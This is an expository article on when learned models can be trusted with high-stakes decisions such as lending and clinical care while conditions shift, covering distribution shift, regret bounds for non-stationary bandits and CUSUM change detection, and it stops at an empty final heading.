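# Delegating high-stakes decisions to learned models when conditions change faster than they can be learned

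## What is being delegated, and what "too fast to learn" means

A learned model is a program whose rule for predicting or deciding comes from data rather than from a programmer. Lenders use learned models to approve loans, and hospitals use them to identify the patients most at risk. Armies, traders and government agencies use them too. The data come from the past, but the economies, diseases, opponents and prices that these decisions depend on keep changing, sometimes within days. Can a model keep up with these changes, and if not, what should decide instead?

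Delegation is a matter of degree. Upstart (2023), an American company whose software underwrites loans for banks and credit unions, reported that more than two-thirds of its loans were instant and fully automated. A hospital risk score, by contrast, often goes to a clinician who can ignore it. American federal guidance classifies uses of AI by whether a model's output is the "principal basis" of a decision, a phrase from the 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI by OMB, the White House budget office. According to OPM's *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, guidance from the federal personnel office, the output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Human oversight alone does not take a use out of that category. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated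 Decision-Making* is broader, covering technology that assists a human decision-maker as well as technology that replaces one. The American test is more useful when conditions change, because it distinguishes an official who really checks the data, and so has some chance of noticing the change, from one who only signs and has very little.

### How a model learns, and what its accuracy covers

A lender, for example, has records of each past applicant's inputs, X (income, debts, payment history), and outcome, Y (repaid or defaulted). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by running the formula over the records, comparing each prediction with what happened, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the average error. After many passes, the formula gives a usable estimate of P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Engineers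 then test the model on records not used in training. If it does well, they deploy it, usually with the parameters fixed.

That test is good evidence on one condition, which Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, state at the outset: the training data and the later cases must come from the same distribution. In practice, they add, this rarely holds. The records the engineers held back usually come from the same years as the rest, so a good score on them is a score for those years. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of theory that puts the point as an inequality, in outline:

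error on new cases ≤ error on cases like the training data + a measure of how far the two differ

If the difference is small, the test score is a roughly accurate guide to how the model will perform in use. If it is large, the inequality allows almost any error, so the model may still do well, but its test score is no guarantee. Testing in a later year or at another hospital helps less than one might hope. *Validation is not enough* argues that, in clinical AI, such tests estimate performance under conditions similar to the test data, while hospitals keep changing their workflows, record-keeping and care pathways after the test is over.

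Holzinger and Colletti measured the decay. One of their datasets holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, each labeled with the student's sex. They trained models on all the portraits up to a given period and tested them on earlier and later ones. Hairstyles and clothes changed over the century, and accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew. Across this and two text datasets, the models that scored best inside the training period relied on sharp, local details and degraded fastest. Models built on general-purpose image or text encoders scored lower at first but declined more slowly. A developer who picks the model with the highest test score may therefore pick the one that will lose accuracy fastest.

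More data does not always help either. A complex model needs many examples, and in a changing market more examples can only come from earlier years, which may no longer resemble the present. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) shows that a simple model trained on a short history can therefore outperform a complex model trained on a long one.

### Kinds of distribution shift

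A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is now used on. The joint probability of an input X and an outcome Y can be factored in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the link from inputs to outcome stays as it was. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
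- Label shift: the outcome rates change, while the cases with each outcome look as they did before. In flu season more of a clinic's patients have flu, but a flu patient has the same symptoms as in summer.
- Concept drift: the link itself changes, so that the same inputs come to mean a different outcome. Borrowers with the same income and the same payment history default more often once the economy turns.

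Label shift also changes P(Y | X), by Bayes' rule, but anyone who knows the new outcome rate can correct for it fairly easily by rescaling the old predictions. Concept drift has no such general correction. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls it perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what the model estimates. Concept drift can also happen without any change in the inputs. A camera operator can see that night has fallen, but a lender whose applicants look exactly as they did last year can't detect the change until some of them stop paying.

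Real changes seldom fit only one definition, as Holzinger and Colletti point out. The COVID-19 pandemic is a standard example of concept drift, and *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites it as one for models that predict how many patients a hospital will have. Complications of the disease brought in more high-risk patients, while people with milder illness stayed away. This change in patients also changed the models' inputs, so it was covariate shift as well.

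### Three speeds

How well a model keeps up depends on how fast conditions change, how fast informative outcomes arrive, and how fast anyone can alter the decisions. These three speeds are easy to confuse, but improving one does not by itself improve the others.

**How fast conditions change** varies widely between fields. In the US Veterans Health Administration, the share of patients whom a national risk algorithm flagged correctly fell from 1.8% to 1.4% over the years covered by *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. That kind of fall can occur because the model misses more bad outcomes or because there are fewer to catch. Consumer credit can change within a year. Paul Gu of Upstart recalled on the company's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, that every type of borrower was doing better than expected in mid-2021 and almost every type was doing worse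 than expected by mid-2022.

**How fast informative outcomes arrive** determines how soon anyone can tell whether the decisions were right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth contrasted a weather forecaster, who soon finds out whether it rained, with an emergency physician, who may never hear how the patient fared (retold for teachers in Didau's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). Lending lies in between. Upstart (2026) puts the gap between a borrower's first missed payment and default at three to five months, and its models track borrowers' monthly movement through the stages of delinquency to avoid waiting for defaults. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) stress in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that the true outcome in clinics is often late or expensive to establish, and sometimes impossible to obtain.

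**How fast anyone can alter the decisions** depends partly on engineering and partly on what the decisions are. Retraining, testing and approving a new model takes time. Some newer systems avoid that step by reading a record of recent events as part of their input and adjusting their behaviour without changing their parameters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such systems, identifies the difficulty as telling which parts of the record still describe the present world, since an old episode can be misleading now but useful again when old conditions return. Even an instant adjustment affects only new decisions. Upstart aims for the fastest response in its market to a changing economy, but it tells investors that when conditions worsen significantly after it has underwritten a group of loans, those loans will typically default more than it expected.

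Whether conditions change too fast to learn depends on how quickly they change relative to how quickly the model sees the outcomes of its decisions. A trading program that gets thousands of outcomes a minute may be able to learn a pattern that lasts one afternoon, while a pattern that lasts a year may be gone before a mortgage lender has seen one full set of results. Theorists measure the loss from lagging as dynamic regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a decision-maker who made the best choice at every moment.

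*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns the idea into a working test for systems that learn by trial and reward. On this account, the usual failure is that a system could adapt eventually but cannot recover safe behaviour in the time it has. The test compares the demand, A, with the system's capacity, C. A is the size of the change in conditions that the system forecasts over a short horizon. C is a cautious estimate, from earlier runs, of the largest change after which the system brought its safety violations back below a tolerated rate in the time allowed. If A/C is above 1, the change is too fast for ordinary learning, and the system tightens its safety limits and replaces risky actions with the safest one available.

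In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, where the traffic had a 50% chance of switching to a new pattern at every step, the method cut violations mainly in the short windows around the switches, which is where it should help. Its weak point is that C is based on changes the system has already encountered, so an unfamiliar kind of change could exceed the real capacity while the ratio still looks safe.

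### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes if an error would cause serious harm, be hard to reverse, or happen in many places at once.

OMB's list of high-impact uses is a fair guide to how much harm a wrong decision can do. OMB counts AI as "high-impact" when its output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, a person's access to credit, housing or employment, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact include medical diagnosis, bail and parole, and attacks that could seriously injure people.

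Canada's directive gives more weight to reversibility. The 2023 version sorts automated decisions into four levels, from those whose effects are often "reversible and brief" to those whose effects are often "irreversible and perpetual", and requires a human to make the final decision at the higher levels. Reversibility matters more when conditions are changing. A benefits office can wait for evidence that its model is out of date if it can restore the payments it wrongly stopped, but a surgeon can't rely on later evidence in the same way, because removing an organ can't be undone.

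Errors in many places at once come from monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures coincide. The organisations need not buy the same product, since models that share components or training data can also fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against using an analogy with crop failure to settle the matter, and doubts that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. That doubt concerns fairness between individuals, and does not address the simpler worry that ten lenders whose models all learned from the same calm decade will all be wrong in the same month.

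OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes in the context of use or in the data, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* suggests more frequent reviews where a system affects many people or its environment changes rapidly. Practice seems to lag well behind. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

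### A lender as a worked example

A hypothetical lender illustrates the three speeds. It makes 100 loans a week in one segment, a group of applicants its model treats alike. In the training data, 5% of such borrowers defaulted, so the model estimates a 5% probability of default. Then the economy worsens, and the true probability for each new loan jumps to 10% and stays there. Applicants arrive in the same numbers and look the same in every detail the lender records, so this is pure concept drift. The lender learns each loan's full outcome 12 months after making it, though missed payments give earlier hints.

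Conditions here change overnight and outcomes take a year. The lender could change its approvals within days, if only it knew that it should.

A doubling is harsher than what real lenders currently face, though not absurdly so. Upstart publishes an index of how far the economy has pushed defaults on its personal loans above or below their long-run average. On November 3, 2026, the index was 1.53, or 53% above average, by the company's own estimate. Upstart says it cannot accurately forecast the economy, so the index measures current conditions and does not predict the next jump.

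### The main positions

One view is that better and faster models will be enough. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) provides much of the argument for this view. It argues that powerful AI makes central decisions more feasible because it can turn knowledge that only the person on the spot used to have into data, and can process far more data than any human head office.

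Others hold that markets or local decisions remain necessary because no central body can gather scattered knowledge quickly enough to make good decisions, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that the same AI could just as well give headquarters' expertise to the owner of a single restaurant.

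Others, especially in medicine, hold that human judgement remains necessary. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* argues that handing a task to AI presupposes a "stable world" that does not evolve unexpectedly, a condition much of medicine does not meet. In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2023) also separates stable problems such as chess from ill-defined situations that can change without warning. He reports that a simple rule modelled on the human habit of trusting the latest information predicted flu substantially better than Google's big-data system. But that rule was itself an algorithm, so the result supports using simple rules and recent data more than it supports leaving the decision to a person.

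The remaining position is that the answer depends on the feedback available. It draws on Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or biased. The engineer Brooker (2019) applies this distinction to the design of safe systems in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. Hogarth was writing about human intuition, and the argument counts against the emergency physician as much as against the model, because neither can learn from a case if nobody finds out what happened to the patient.

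## How fast a changing environment can be learned

Good feedback is necessary for learning, but it does not guarantee that a learner keeps up with change. Even a learner that receives every outcome immediately must estimate current conditions from past outcomes. When conditions change quickly, only a few of those outcomes are recent enough to be useful. The resulting loss of accuracy can be calculated with a little algebra.

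### The window trade-off

Suppose a learner wants to know a probability, such as the current default rate in one group of borrowers, and estimates it by averaging the last r outcomes. The average is off for two reasons. Chance makes small samples unrepresentative, and this sampling error is about s/√r, where s is the standard deviation of a single outcome. The older outcomes also date from a time when the probability was different. If it moves by at most D from one observation to the next (the drift rate), the oldest outcome in the window is out of date by about D·r at most, and the drift error of the average is no larger than that. Adding the two gives a cautious estimate of the total:

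error ≈ s/√r + D·r

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −s/(2r^(3/2)) + D, equals zero, which gives:

best window: r = (s/2D)^(2/3)

remaining error ≈ 1.89 · s^(2/3) · D^(1/3)

For a yes-or-no outcome, s is at most 0.5. With s = 0.5 and a slow drift of D = 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point per observation, the best window is about 184 observations and the error is about 0.055, so an estimate of 30% could easily be off by five or six percentage points. At D = 0.1, the best window is about 2 observations and the error is about 0.55. That is useless for a probability, since always answering 50% could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

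Because the error grows with the cube root of the drift, the drift has to slow by a factor of eight to halve the error. More frequent observations also help, but only modestly. A lender that made twice as many loans a week would halve the drift between loans, and its error would fall by about a fifth.

If the hypothetical lender's default rate rose steadily from 5% to 10% over a year, instead of jumping, the best window at 100 loans a week would cover between five and six weeks, with an error of under two percentage points. But this assumes that the lender learns each outcome immediately. If outcomes arrived a year late, the rate would have risen five points before the lender saw the first one.

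The same trade-off applies to whole predictive models. A model's sampling error grows with its flexibility, measured by its VC dimension, ν. The best guaranteed error under drift is of order (νD)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that order in general. The same drift therefore causes more error in a more flexible model, which helps explain why simple models can predict returns better than complex ones in a changing market.

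In practice nobody knows D, and earlier methods needed an upper limit on it in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs no such limit and never estimates the drift. It starts from the latest observation and keeps doubling the window, each time comparing the results from the last r observations with those from the last 2r. If the results differ by no more than chance could explain, the algorithm doubles the window again. If they differ by more, conditions must have changed substantially within the longer window, so the algorithm stops and keeps the shorter one. The comparison can miss a slow drift, but a drift too small to distinguish from sampling noise adds little to the error that the noise already causes. If the observations are independent, the final error is, with high probability, within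 a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window.

Everyday tools are cruder because, according to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), the vast majority of drift detectors leave the window size to the user. Choosing the window well does not lower the limit. At D = 0.1, the best window is still two observations.

### From estimates to decisions

A lender or a hospital also has to choose, and it usually sees only the result of the choice it made. Theorists model this as a multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several options and receives a reward that depends partly on chance. It learns about an option only by picking it, so it must sometimes accept a lower reward to learn, which is called exploration. Its dynamic regret is the total reward it misses by not picking the best option in each round.

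The lowest achievable regret depends on the total variation, V, which is the largest change in any option's average reward in each round, summed over all T rounds. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) proved that this regret is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. A learner that knows V can achieve it with a sliding window of the right length. Dividing by T gives a loss per round of (V/T)^(1/3). Since V/T is the average drift per round, this is again the cube root of D.

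Over 10,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation of 10 implies a regret of order 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If the total variation V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the regret per round never shrinks. No method can therefore drive regret per round to zero against arbitrary change, as *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes before designing a pricing method for markets whose variation is bounded.

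When an environment changes in jumps, the number of jumps is a better measure of change than their total size. If the best option changes S times in T rounds, the achievable regret is of order √(ST), or roughly 200 for four changes in 10,000 rounds. Earlier methods either counted every change in any option, including changes that left the best option the same, or needed to know S in advance. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) presents an algorithm that avoids both problems. The algorithm keeps a list of options that might still be the best and drops an option once there is enough evidence against it. It also retries dropped options at random intervals, in case one has improved. When the list is empty, the best option must have changed, and the algorithm starts again.

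### Why no method can do better

The proof that V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is a lower bound uses an imaginary opponent, called nature, that divides the T rounds into blocks of H rounds and sets a new problem at the start of each block. The problem stays the same within a block, but the best option is better than the others by only about 1/√H.

Telling apart two options that differ by g takes about 1/g² observations. If the environment changes after every block of H rounds and the gap is 1/√H, the learner needs about H observations, which is the whole block. By the time it can identify the better option, the environment has changed. The learner therefore picks the wrong option for a good share of each block and loses about H · 1/√H = √H per block. Over T rounds, which contain T/H blocks, the total loss is about T/√H.

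Shorter blocks make this loss larger, but the total variation can't exceed V. Each new problem adds about 1/√H of variation, so T/H of them add T/H^(3/2). The shortest block allowed is therefore H = (T/V)^(2/3). Substituting this into T/√H gives a loss of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

With T = 10,000 rounds and a limit of V = 10 on total change, the environment can go through 100 blocks of 100 rounds, each with a gap of about 0.1 between the best option and the others. The learner loses about 10 in each block, or 1,000 in all. This loss doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm or computing power, because each block ends before there is enough evidence to identify the best option.

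Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) point out in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* that the same order of regret is unavoidable in general even when the learner sees the results of every option in every round. Complete feedback makes a large difference when the results contain no noise. In that case, a learner that sees every option loses only a fixed amount after a single change, however long the horizon T, while a learner that sees only the results of its own choice still loses about √T. This is because a rejected option can become the best without any sign in the results of the option now in use, so the learner has to keep trying rejected options, which adds to its loss.

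Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the costs of noise and checking. With A options, a total noise variance of at most Q and a total variation of at most B (the quantity called V above), the lowest achievable regret is, within a logarithmic factor:

min{ T, A + √(AQ) + (AQBT)^(1/3) + √(AT)·min{B, √B} }

The terms inside the sum are the losses from trying each option once, averaging out noise in a stable environment, averaging out noise while the environment changes, and checking the options not in use. Setting Q to zero removes the two middle terms but not the last, so even noise-free data would not eliminate the loss from checking other options.

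Zhang also shows that, even with noiseless rewards, a single policy that has to handle every level of variation must in some cases do worse than a policy told the level in advance, by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4). Cheung and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2019. Their method guaranteed only V^(1/4)·T^(3/4) when V was unknown. Yang and colleagues deal with unknown variation by running several copies of a pricing algorithm that discard their old data at different intervals, and shifting weight toward the copies that earn more.

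MASTER, a method published by Wei and Luo in 2021, achieves the best order of growth without knowing the variation, but that order leaves out constant factors. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) calculates that MASTER's mechanism for detecting change is ineffective for horizons up to at least 1.24 billion rounds, and that its guarantees are not useful below about 4×10^14 rounds. A lender making 100 loans a week would need more than 200,000 years to reach 1.24 billion. Simpler methods built around explicit change detection did better in the paper's experiments. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what is impossible than for choosing a product.

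### Only unpredictable changes in the best option matter

Counting changes treats each one as equally hard to foresee, and counting variation includes movements that make no difference to the decision. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use a measure that avoids both problems. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), which is zero when the value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. The entropy rate of the best action, written H̄ here, is the average new uncertainty per round about which action is best. Roughly, it is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew every previous best action. Their main theorem is:

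average regret per round ≤ √(Γ · H̄)

The information ratio for a round is the square of the expected regret divided by the information that the round provides about the best option, and Γ is its highest value over all rounds. For Thompson sampling, a widely used method that picks each option with the probability that it is currently the best, Γ is at most 2σ²K, where K is the number of options and σ measures the noise in the rewards.

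The proof combines two bounds. By the definition of Γ, the squared regret in any round is at most Γ times the information gained in that round. Over T rounds, the information gained about the sequence of best actions is at most the entropy of the whole sequence, which measures all there is to learn about it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of the regrets, and dividing by T gives the theorem.

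With two options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. If the best option switches at random, once every 1,000 rounds on average, H̄ is about 0.008 and the limit on regret is about 0.09 per round. If it switches once every 10 rounds on average, the limit is about 0.57. Choosing by coin toss would lose at most 0.5 per round on average, so the limit is useless in this second case. Min and Russo also construct problems in which no algorithm can do much better than their limit, so a loose proof is not the only reason it is weak here.

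Predictable change is much easier to learn. Min and Russo give the example of a system with a strong daily rhythm, in which the best action changes almost every hour. If the learner knows the daily pattern, the entropy rate includes only the random variation from day to day and hour to hour, which may be small even though the environment would seem hopeless if judged by the number of switches.

Their simulation shows that a change common to all options is also harmless. It has two options, such as two designs being tested on a website. Each option's average reward is the sum of a common part, shared by both, and a part of its own. In the plotted example, the common part varies over about 10 periods and the separate parts over about 50. The rewards swing widely, yet the best option changes only five times in 1,000 periods. They then ran Thompson sampling, and versions of it that used only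 the last 10, 50 or 100 observations, with many combinations of the two speeds, and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. Regret depended on how fast the separate parts changed, with almost no effect from the speed of the common part.

The result is encouraging for choices between similar options, such as two advertisements or two prompts to take medicine, but it applies poorly to lending. When a recession makes every borrower riskier, the return on approving a loan falls, while the return on rejecting it stays at zero. The change affects all borrowers but only one of the two options, so the best decision on a marginal applicant can change suddenly. The result also applies only to choices. It doesn't help a bank that needs the actual default rate to set an interest rate or a reserve, even when the risk of all its borrowers changes together.

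Min and Russo also connect learning with communication. In their setup, an observer who knows the true state of the environment sends messages to a decision-maker who does not. Shannon's theory of communication implies that the decision-maker can always take the best action only if the messages carry information faster than the entropy rate of the best action. If the decision-maker accepts an average loss of D per round (here a tolerated loss, not the drift rate), a lower rate is enough, and the rate-distortion function, R(D), gives the minimum. The achievable regret is at most the smallest value of D + √(Γ·R(D)).

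This version also covers slow drift, which the entropy rate handles badly. Two nearly equal options can constantly trade places as the best one, which produces a high entropy rate even though choosing the wrong one adds almost no regret. A decision-maker who switches only when the current option is worse than the best by more than D needs a number of bits per round proportional to v/D, where v is the average variation per round in the gaps between options. Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order (Γv)^(1/3), the same cube root as before. Shocks common to all options don't change the gaps, so they again have no effect.

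### Environments too erratic to track

When the best option changes faster than anyone can find it, a learner that keeps looking for it wastes its effort. Min and Russo propose a less ambitious target, which they call a satisficing action sequence after Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. The target could be the best sequence of actions with at most m switches, or the single option with the highest long-run average. Their second theorem replaces the best action in the first theorem with this weaker target. The shortfall from the target is at most the square root of the product of the information ratio (the squared shortfall per unit of information gained about the target) and the rate of information needed to follow the target. A target that rarely changes needs little information, so a learner can come close to it however erratic the environment is.

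Suppose each option's reward is a fixed value plus a part that fluctuates almost independently in every round. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps exploring to learn the current fluctuation, which is gone by the next round. The satisficing version treats the fluctuation as noise and finds the option with the best fixed value. The theorem does not establish whether this weaker target is good enough. During an epidemic, for example, the best constant treatment policy may still be a bad one.

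In many uses, an option only has to be acceptable. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) sets a threshold and counts regret only when the chosen option's average reward falls below it. If the environment never changes, total regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs. If there are two or more stable periods and the learner does not know when one ends, regret grows as L·log T, where L is the number of periods. Knowing the dates of the changes would remove the logarithm. This growth is milder than the title suggests, since log T rises by only half between 10,000 and a million rounds, far more slowly than √T. The more serious restriction is the assumption that at least one option exceeds the threshold in every period, which may not hold in a severe enough crisis.

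Some information is not worth gathering, even when it is easy to get, because it will soon be out of date. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins. The first pays a dollar 99% of the time. The second either always pays a dollar or never does, with equal chances, and after each toss there is a 99% chance that a new coin of the same kind replaces it. One toss of the second coin reveals everything about it, but by the next toss it has probably been replaced. The best policy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a round. Thompson sampling chooses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, because that coin has about an even chance of being the better one at that moment, and so earns an average of at most 75 cents a round.

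Predictive sampling, an alternative to Thompson sampling, takes into account how long information stays useful. In each round, the algorithm draws a plausible sequence of future rewards, calculates each option's expected reward now if that future were true, and picks the highest. If an option changes slowly, the sampled future strongly affects the estimate for today, so the estimates vary from draw to draw and the algorithm tries the option fairly often. The future contains little evidence about today when an option changes quickly, so the estimate stays near its average and the algorithm picks the option only if that average is high. Predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in all the paper's simulations of changing environments.

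*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) goes further by rewarding the learner for information about which options will be best in later rounds. In one of its examples, the environment is drawn afresh every round, so nothing learned now can help later. The method therefore always picks the option with the higher average. It earns 0.35 per round against 0.325 for Thompson sampling, a small difference that comes entirely from not exploring.

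### What the bounds assume

Most of these limits describe worst cases. The V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) floor holds for the hardest environment with a given amount of variation, and conditions in real markets and hospitals do not usually change just before the learner has adapted to the last change. A real learner may therefore do much better than the floor suggests. The results are too optimistic in other ways, because most of the models assume that the learner sees the result of each choice immediately and that its decisions do not alter the environment.

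These analyses also limit how bad a single outcome can be. Wei and colleagues, for example, keep every loss between 0 and 1. Rescaling can fit a loss a thousand times larger than the usual one into that range, but the usual loss then becomes 0.001, so a regret of 0.01 per round is ten times the usual loss.

The learner also has to survive its own exploration. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all guarantees of low regret assume mistakes are recoverable. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is only 1% per round, which would be excellent if the losses were small sums of money. But if each round carried a 1% chance of irreparable disaster, the chance of getting through all 10,000 would be effectively zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total added risk, not only the average per round, to approach zero.

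In their model, the learner can ask a mentor what to do, as an AI system might ask a supervising doctor. They prove that in general a learner must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one case is probably safe in similar ones, both the added risk and the rate of asking can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to settings where actions permanently change the learner's situation. The learner acts alone in states close to those it has asked about and asks for help elsewhere.

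This theory is among the most relevant to high-stakes delegation, but it helps less when conditions change fast, because the mentor in the 2024 model follows a fixed policy. Under concept drift, a case can look exactly like one from last year but need a different answer. A learner that queries the mentor only about unfamiliar cases would not query it about this one.

The best way around the limits is to know how things change, as with the daily rhythm that made hourly changes harmless. Min and Russo suggest that a company that has run thousands of website tests could use them to estimate how fast preferences usually shift. Song and colleagues show that such knowledge can even prepare a learner for a sudden break. In their example, the learner chooses among six options in each of 100 rounds, and everything changes after round 50. The sixth option is never the best before the change, but its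 average reward indicates which option will be best afterwards. Methods that look only for the current best option rarely try it. Song and colleagues' method tries it early, loses somewhat more in the first half, and then finds the new best option almost immediately after the change.

The method's designer must specify beforehand that the sixth option carries this information, or the method must learn it from records of many similar environments. A hospital has such records for winter flu but not for a new disease. A rule for how conditions change, fitted to past data, can itself go out of date.

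## How long it takes to detect a change

A few bad results are weak evidence that a model is outdated, because some bad results are normal. If a lender expects 5 defaults in every 100 loans and gets 8, its borrowers may have become riskier, or it may have been unlucky. Even if the default rate were still 5%, about one in eight batches of 100 loans would contain 8 or more defaults. If the lender raised an alarm for every such batch, people would soon ignore the alarms, but if it waited until it was nearly certain, it would detect a real change late. The detection delay therefore depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate and how much evidence each observation provides.

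### The CUSUM rule

The standard way to weigh this evidence is the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It gives each observation a score:

Z = ln(probability of the observation under the new conditions / its probability under the old ones)

The score is positive if the observation fits the new conditions better and negative if it fits the old ones better. For the hypothetical lender whose default rate jumps from 5% to 10%, a default scores ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693 and a repaid loan scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. The rule then has four steps:

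1. Start a running total, W, at zero.
2. Add the score of each new observation to W.
3. If W falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when W reaches a fixed threshold.

One default raises W by about as much as 13 repayments lower it. At the old rate there are 19 repayments for every default, so W keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate there are only nine, so W rises by about 0.2 for every ten loans. Without the reset, years of good loans would build up a large negative total that a later run of defaults would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

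### Lorden's bound

Statisticians call the average score per observation under the new conditions the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It measures how fast evidence of the change builds up, in units called nats. It is zero if the old and new conditions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the lender, KL = 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.021 nats per loan.

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any detection rule can be. Suppose false alarms come on average no more often than once in G observations. Then, for large G:

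detection delay ≥ about ln(G) / KL

The delay here is the average delay when the change comes at the worst moment for the detector. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that CUSUM with a threshold of ln(G) respects the false-alarm limit, and that its delay approaches this bound as G grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any G, if the threshold is set so that false alarms come exactly once in G observations on average.

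Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a more general version of the bound by dividing time into blocks of f observations. If false alarms occur on average once every G observations, at least one block has a false-alarm chance of at most f/G. Suppose the change comes at the start of that block. An alarm inside the block is likely only if the data there fit the new conditions better than the old ones by a factor of roughly G, which means a total score of about ln(G). The score rises by an average of KL per observation, so reaching that total takes about ln(G)/KL observations.

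At 100 loans a week, one false alarm in 10,000 loans is about one every two years. If the lender accepts that rate, the formula gives 9.21/0.0207, or about 446 completed loans. That is four and a half weeks of lending, plus the 12 months the lender waits for each outcome. The table shows the number of completed loans for other jumps from 5% and other false-alarm limits.

| New default rate | KL (nats per loan) | G = 1,000 | G = 10,000 | G = 100,000 |
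|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.0038 | 1,835 | 2,446 | 3,058 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 334 | 446 | 557 |
| 20% | 0.1398 | 49 | 66 | 82 |

The size of the jump affects detection time far more than the tolerance for false alarms does. For small jumps, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the jump, so a jump half as large takes nearly four times as many loans to detect. The false-alarm limit affects detection time only through its logarithm, so accepting ten times as many false alarms would let the lender detect the jump only 112 loans sooner.

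The figure of 446 is conservative, because the formula becomes exact only for very large G and each loan provides little evidence. With a threshold of 9.21, false alarms would come only once in several hundred thousand loans. If the lender calculated the true false-alarm rate and lowered the threshold until false alarms came once in 10,000 loans, the average delay would fall to about 200 loans. But the lender would need to know both default rates in advance to do that calculation.

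At a rate of one false alarm every two years per segment, a lender that monitored 50 segments of this size would get one about every two weeks. In a single segment, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 loans would be about 63%. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point out in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* that with any fixed threshold, this chance approaches 100% as time goes on. Their alternative is a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts, but makes detection slower. With a limit of 5%, one version of their rule would put the lender's threshold at about 22 by the ten-thousandth loan, more than twice the fixed one.

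### When the new conditions are unknown

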